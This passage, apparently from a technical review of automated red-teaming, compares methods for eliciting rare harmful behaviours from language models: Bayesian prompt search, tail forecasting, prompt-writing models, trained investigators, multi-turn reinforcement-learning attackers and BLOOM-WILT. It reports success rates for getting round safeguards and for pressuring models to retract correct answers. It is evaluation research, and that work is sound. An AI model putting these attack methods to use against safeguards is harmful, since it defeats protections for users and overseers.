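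If a search finds no hits, the evaluator can still bound the average elicitation probability of the prompts it tested, but not of the rest. When the starting prompts and settings are fixed and every score is zero, the search always follows the same path, so the earlier formula for the chance of at least one hit applies to the prompts on that path. If their elicitation probabilities averaged more than 1.2% over 250 queries, the chance of finding no hits would be below 5%. Even so, a tested prompt with a high elicitation probability may have failed on its only query.

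An evaluator who wants both a search and a bound can divide the budget. With 250 queries, for example, using 100 for random sampling would put an upper bound of about 3% on the hit rate if none of them hit, and would leave 150 for the search. The random queries can also serve as the search's starting data.

### Forecasting beyond the sample

The rule of three bounds an average, but the worst prompt among millions may matter more. Jones and colleagues forecast that prompt's elicitation probability from those of a random sample. They transform each probability p into −log(−log p) and assume that, among the highest values, the log of the share of prompts above a given value falls linearly with that value. They fit a line to the ten highest values and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

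As a simplified example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.001, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.01. The corresponding values of −log p are 6.9 and 4.6, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts reduces −log p by a third. If this pattern continues, two more tenfold increases reduce it to 2.05. The forecast for the highest probability among 100,000 prompts is therefore about 0.13, although only about one prompt in a sample of 1,000 would exceed 0.01.

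Across all tests of dangerous chemical and biological instructions, the forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the transformed values. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

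The method needs many queries when the target model returns only text, because elicitation probabilities must then be estimated by repeated sampling. Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 responses for each prompt, so a sample of 1,000 prompts would take at least 100,000 queries. They suggest reducing this number by stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to have the highest elicitation probabilities.

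Forecasts can also help an evaluator choose a source of candidate prompts. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from a model that cost 10 to 100 times as much. They picked the source with the higher maximum 63% of the time, against 54% for always choosing the source that won more often. When the two maxima differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

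The scores from a Bayesian search can't replace the random sample. The search is designed to find high scores, so its ten highest values don't show how common such prompts are, and a line fitted to them would overestimate the risk. If the search missed the relevant region, the line would underestimate the risk. Even with a random sample, the forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. That assumption fails when attackers adapt their prompts to the model.

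## How the method compares with other ways of searching

Methods for finding prompts require different resources. Some train a second model, some need the target model's token probabilities, and some take more work to write prompts than to test them. To compare the methods, one has to choose how to measure resource use, and the ranking can depend on that choice.

### Building a prompt token by token

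Zhang and colleagues compared their upper-confidence search with two methods that build prompts from individual tokens. RLPROMPT uses reinforcement learning to train a network that writes a prompt one token at a time. The network gets a reward only after the target model has responded to the whole prompt. BDPL (black-box discrete prompt learning) keeps a probability distribution over tokens for each position in the prompt. It draws prompts from these distributions, scores them, and shifts probability towards tokens that appeared in high-scoring prompts.

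BDPL estimates its gradient in much the same way as probabilistic reparameterisation, described earlier, but it sends each draw to the target model. Reparameterisation scores each draw with the surrogate, which uses no queries.

This comparison used the same task and 1,000-call budget as the earlier refinement tests, in which the target model solved optimisation problems described in words. Each call contained five problems, and the score was the share solved. The table shows accuracy on problems not used in the search, again averaged over three runs.

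| Method | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| RLPROMPT | 30.2% | 26.9% |
| BDPL | 33.8% | 29.7% |
| UCB search of a fixed list | 37.4% | 31.4% |

The method led RLPROMPT by 2.6 standard errors with the first model and 2.0 with the second. It led BDPL by only 1.9 and 1.0 standard errors, and by less than one percentage point on the hardest problems with either model. Refinement beyond the list, covered earlier, widened both leads.

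The surrogate may not account for all of the UCB search's advantage. The UCB search chose from prompts derived from twenty hand-picked examples, whereas a method that builds prompts from tokens probably has to learn first what a sensible instruction looks like. Both token methods were also still improving when the calls ran out, so more calls might change the ranking.

The surrogate has a clearer advantage when the behaviour is rare and scored 0 or 1. While every reward is zero, the policy gradient is also zero, so a token method keeps sampling at random from the same distribution. An upper confidence bound with a fixed length scale at least moves the search away from prompts that have already failed.

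### Language models that write prompts

APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer) and OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting) use a language model to write prompts. In APE, the writer model proposes instructions, the method tests them, and the writer model produces variations on the best. OPRO gives the writer model earlier prompts with their scores and instructs it to write better ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested both on a task in which GPT-4o picks the better of two answers to a question. The score was the log probability of the answer that people preferred minus the log probability of the other. A score of 1.42 means odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of the preferred answer, and 2.11 means about 8 to 1.

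| Budget | UCB search | APE | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | **1.42** | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| 5 million tokens | **1.73** | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| 10 million tokens | **2.11** | 2.07 | 1.96 |
| 10 calls | **1.21** | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 50 calls | 1.55 | 1.86 | **2.02** |

UCB search led at every token budget but came last at 50 calls. The rankings differ because UCB search used fewer tokens per call. Fifty calls took about 3.1 million tokens with UCB search, 8.6 million with APE and 15.5 million with OPRO. APE used about 65% of its tokens to write prompts and OPRO more than 70%, while UCB search created its candidates with an autoencoder, which used no language-model tokens. OPRO also used more tokens per call as its history got longer, averaging about 210,000 over the first ten calls and 335,000 over the next forty.

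At these rates, 2 million tokens are enough for about 32 calls with UCB search, 12 with APE and 10 with OPRO. UCB search did better under a token limit because it could test more prompts, but the prompts written by language models improved faster per call.

A "call" here seems to mean one test of a prompt, not counting the tokens used to write it. If 35% of APE's 8.6 million tokens were used for testing, that is 3.0 million, almost exactly what UCB search used for the same number of calls. Each call used about 60,000 tokens, far more than a single short query.

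An evaluator should compare methods by whichever resource is scarce. If the target model's developer limits queries, or a person has to score each response, the number of tests matters most, and a language-model writer did better at 50 calls. If the evaluator pays for every token, UCB search did better on a small budget, but its lead over APE is only 0.04 at 10 million tokens. A total token count can also mislead, because the writer's tokens and the target model's may have different prices.

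The share spent on writing also depends on how many responses each prompt gets. Writing takes the larger share if each new prompt gets one response, but only a small share if each gets 250, as in some of the ReElicit experiments.

These results come from the developers of the UCB search, who also ran APE and OPRO themselves, and the scores have no error bars. The lead at 10 calls is particularly hard to interpret. The search normally begins with 15 warm-up evaluations, so unless one call covered several evaluations, it had not yet used its surrogate to choose any prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the prompts, and a stronger model might need fewer attempts.

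The writers' prompts were also easier to read. OPRO, for example, produced formal, grammatical instructions, unlike the often garbled prompts from the autoencoder.

### Investigator models

APE, OPRO and Bayesian optimisation all need a new search for each behaviour. Li and colleagues instead train an investigator, a language model that reads a description of a target behaviour and writes prompts to elicit it. Training takes a lot of compute, but the investigator can then write prompts for behaviours that were not in its training.

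1. Give the target model a large number of ordinary texts and record its responses.
2. Swap each pair, and train the investigator to produce the text when it sees the response.
3. Have the investigator write several prompts for each new target string. Train it to prefer the prompts that give the string a higher probability under the target model.
4. Repeat step 3 with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written.

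The reward in step 4 is

log p(y | x) − λ · log q(x | y),

where p is the probability that the target model responds to prompt x with string y, and q is the probability that the earlier investigators would write x for that string. Suppose λ is 0.5. A familiar prompt with p = 0.5 and q = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.46, while an unusual one with p = 0.3 and q = 0.001 gets 2.25. The investigator therefore learns new strategies even if they work slightly less often. In a test on web text, this lowered the average log probability of the target string from −0.92 to −1.15 but raised the best of several attempts from −0.62 to −0.53.

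When a rubric defines the target behaviour, the search needs an extra stage. One model writes a response that would satisfy the rubric, and the investigator then looks for a prompt that produces it. In a preliminary test, optimising prompts directly against the judge's score did no better than stopping after step 2.

Li and colleagues tested the rubric method on 3,600 common misconceptions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target model. The investigator wrote 25 prompts for each misconception. For 85% of the misconceptions, at least one prompt drew a response that the judge counted as an endorsement. Pooling 75 prompts from three rounds of training raised this to 93%. On a second set of rubrics, based on descriptions of disordered behaviour in a psychiatric manual, the success rate was 81%.

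A best-of-25 rate is a poor measure of how often a single prompt succeeds. If all prompts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 7.3% per prompt would be enough for a best-of-25 rate of 85%. Most of the success also came from the first two steps, which reached 82% on misconceptions without optimising against the target model's probabilities.

The published examples show both the strength of the method and a weakness in its judge. To elicit the claim that red angers bulls, the investigator wrote a natural-sounding question about the visual and auditory cues matadors use, without including the false claim. To elicit the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, it wrote a first-person horror story, which the target model continued. This is weak evidence that the model would state the claim as fact.

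### When training pays off

In the web-text experiment, the target model had to answer a million texts in step 1. Four rounds with five prompts for each of 25,000 strings would add 500,000 prompts to score. If a Bayesian search needed 250 queries per behaviour and a trained investigator needed 25, and both were equally successful, the investigator would save queries overall only after about 6,700 behaviours. A developer who checks every new model against thousands of rubrics could reach that number, but an evaluator with one behaviour to test would use fewer queries with the Bayesian search.

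Money may matter more than the number of queries. The researchers ran an open target model on their own hardware, and all the experiments fitted on one machine with eight GPUs. Steps 3 and 4 also need the target model's token probabilities, which a developer may not give to outsiders.

An outsider can train an investigator on an open model and use its prompts on a closed one, but many of the prompts will fail. In a test of eliciting strings that a model should not produce, the success rate was 99% on the model used for training, 76% on a larger model from the same family, and about 10% on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A Bayesian search does not depend on this transfer because it learns from the target model's own responses.

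None of these papers directly compares an investigator with Bayesian optimisation. In the Bayesian red teaming experiments described earlier, the search that edited prompts had a higher hit rate on both pools shown than a model fine-tuned to write prompts. But that model was small and was trained to imitate known hits, with no reward from the target model, so the result may not apply to investigators.

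### Searching through conversations

All the methods above produce one message, but some behaviours appear only over several turns. To elicit these, Huang and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a language model to play the user. This model writes a message, reads the target model's reply, and writes the next message. The rubric scores the whole conversation, and training adjusts only the probabilities of the user's words.

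The simplest version tended to send the same message every turn, so the researchers added a penalty for repeated phrases. They also had the model writing the messages state a strategy before each one, which made it easier to explore different approaches. With a few thousand queries per task, the method succeeded in 45% of cases when the aim was to make the target model retract a correct answer, 19% in a test of memory for earlier turns, and 77% when the aim was to get round safeguards.

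*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) involves no training. It extends BLOOM, an auditing system that uses a language model as the auditor. The auditor reads a one-sentence description of a behaviour, invents scenarios, plays the user and rates each conversation from 0 to 10. BLOOM does not learn from these ratings. In BLOOM-WILT, the auditor sees some earlier conversations with their ratings, writes a new strategy and opening message, and tries again.

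A separate component, LogitTilt, changes how the target model generates its replies. At each token, it combines the model's normal probabilities with those the model would assign if instructed to show the behaviour, and it excludes tokens the unmodified model would almost never choose. LogitTilt requires token probabilities, whereas revising the strategy requires only text.

The main test used one harmful behaviour, 100 scenarios with three turns each, and Qwen3.5-4B as the target model. Every method except the first in the table had about the same computing time. The figures are average ratings converted to percentages, so 51% does not mean that 51% of conversations showed the behaviour.

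| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| One conversation per scenario | 23.5% |
| Best of eight conversations | 51.0% |
| Adding an optimised suffix to the user's message | 31.7% |
| Editing the user's message token by token | 33.5% |
| Revising the strategy | 66.2% |
| LogitTilt | 99.5% |
| Revising the strategy and LogitTilt | 100% |

Repetition alone more than doubled the rating, although part of that gain is probably judge error, because the method keeps the highest of eight ratings. Both token-level searches did worse than repetition. Revising the strategy added 15 points to the best-of-eight rating, which is about three standard errors.

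LogitTilt had a much larger effect, but it finds replies that the target model could give rather than prompts that make such replies likely. Skapars and Manino check that the replies are at least as probable, token by token, as those from the original system. This check is somewhat lenient because adding the two sets of log probabilities also makes likely tokens even more likely to be chosen, though they report that this had only a minor effect.

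Across four small open models and eight behaviours, the combined method beat the original system in 30 of 32 cases. The original system needed many more samples to reach the same ratings. The same language model served as auditor and judge, so the auditor might have learned to write prompts that suited its own judge. However, the judge had instructions to give lower ratings when the user simply asked for the behaviour, and its ratings agreed closely with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

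Bayesian optimisation over a list of prompts cannot easily search conversations, because the best second message depends on the first reply. With 100 possible messages per turn, three turns give a million sequences, and most would not fit the replies. An evaluator could instead search over strategies and let a language model write the messages. Each run of a strategy would then produce a different conversation, so the scores would be noisier and each strategy would need more repeats.

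### What the surrogate adds

| Method | Access to the target model | Training | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB search | Text | A small surrogate | One prompt, plus predictions and uncertainties for the rest |
| RLPROMPT and BDPL | Text | A token policy for each task | A prompt, often hard to read |
| APE and OPRO | Text | None | Readable prompts |
| Investigator | Token probabilities | Up to about a million responses | A model that writes prompts for new behaviours |
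| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | Text | A few thousand queries per task | A model that converses with the target model |
| BLOOM-WILT | Text, or token probabilities for LogitTilt | None | Rated conversations |

None of these methods needs gradients from the target model. Gradient-based searches such as GCG work only on models whose weights the evaluator has, and Li and colleagues note that these searches often produce gibberish.

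Only the surrogate search estimates how uncertain it is about prompts it has not tried. An investigator assigns each prompt a probability, but this measures how likely the investigator is to write the prompt, not how uncertain the prompt's score is. An auditor that has tried eight strategies without success can propose a ninth, but it has no measure of whether the ninth would provide new information or only reword an earlier failure. A surrogate's uncertainty estimates can distinguish these cases, provided that prompts with similar vectors have similar scores.

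### Combining a writer with a surrogate

Hybrid methods use a language model to write fluent text and a surrogate to decide where to search. ProEval, ReElicit and TextBO, described earlier, divide these tasks differently, though TextBO has no explicit surrogate. BOPRO, which Agarwal and colleagues tested on hidden words, molecules and small programs, modifies OPRO by changing which earlier attempts the language model is given.

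Suppose the hidden word is "wordsmith" and the guesses so far are "word" (0.70), "sentence" (0.65), "lock" (0.50) and "metal" (0.49). OPRO shows the writer the highest-scoring guesses, "word" and "sentence". BOPRO uses its surrogate to choose a promising point in the embedding space, then shows the writer the guesses closest to it. These might be "lock" and "metal", which could lead to "locksmith" and then to "wordsmith".

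With Mistral Large as the writer and up to 1,000 guesses, BOPRO's success rate at finding the hidden word across 50 problems was at least 10 percentage points higher than OPRO's. OPRO improved quickly and then stalled, while BOPRO kept improving. BOPRO was only marginally better with GPT-4o, and the gap was also smaller with the much weaker Gemma 2 2B, so the gap didn't consistently grow or shrink with the writer's ability.

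A test with Llama 3.1 8B suggests that the surrogate and the writer both matter. Repeated sampling without feedback solved 14% of the problems, and InstructZero, the soft-prompt search, solved at most 8%. BOPRO solved 67% with log expected improvement, 73% with Thompson sampling and 77% with UCB. In BOReFT's experiment on a similar task, log expected improvement did best and Thompson sampling did worst, so neither ranking can be relied on for a new search.

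The embedding mattered more than the acquisition function. In a version that picked words from a fixed list of 4,000, reducing the embeddings to 10 dimensions by principal component analysis cut the success rate by nearly 40 percentage points.

On the molecule tasks, BOPRO and OPRO reached similar final scores, but OPRO proposed strings that were 40% longer and produced 17% more invalid molecules. The long strings slowed the simulator so much that OPRO finished only 12 of the 58 tasks in the time BOPRO took to finish all of them. A comparison based only on the number of proposals would have missed most of this difference in speed.

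OPRO beat BOPRO on small programs overall, but its performance fell sharply on the quarter of puzzles with the lowest initial scores. Simple repeated sampling, which uses no surrogate, and BOPRO with Thompson sampling did best on these puzzles, with similar results. A search for a rare behaviour usually starts with low scores too, so showing a writer the highest-scoring early prompts may be a poor strategy.

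Zhang and colleagues propose another hybrid but leave it to future work. A language model would write a batch of prompts, a surrogate would allocate tests among them, and the best prompts would seed the next batch. By their figures, if APE tests each new prompt once, it uses roughly 110,000 tokens to write a prompt and 60,000 to test it, so 10 million tokens cover about 58 prompts. Writing only 30 prompts would leave enough tokens for more than 100 tests, which the surrogate could concentrate on the most promising prompts.
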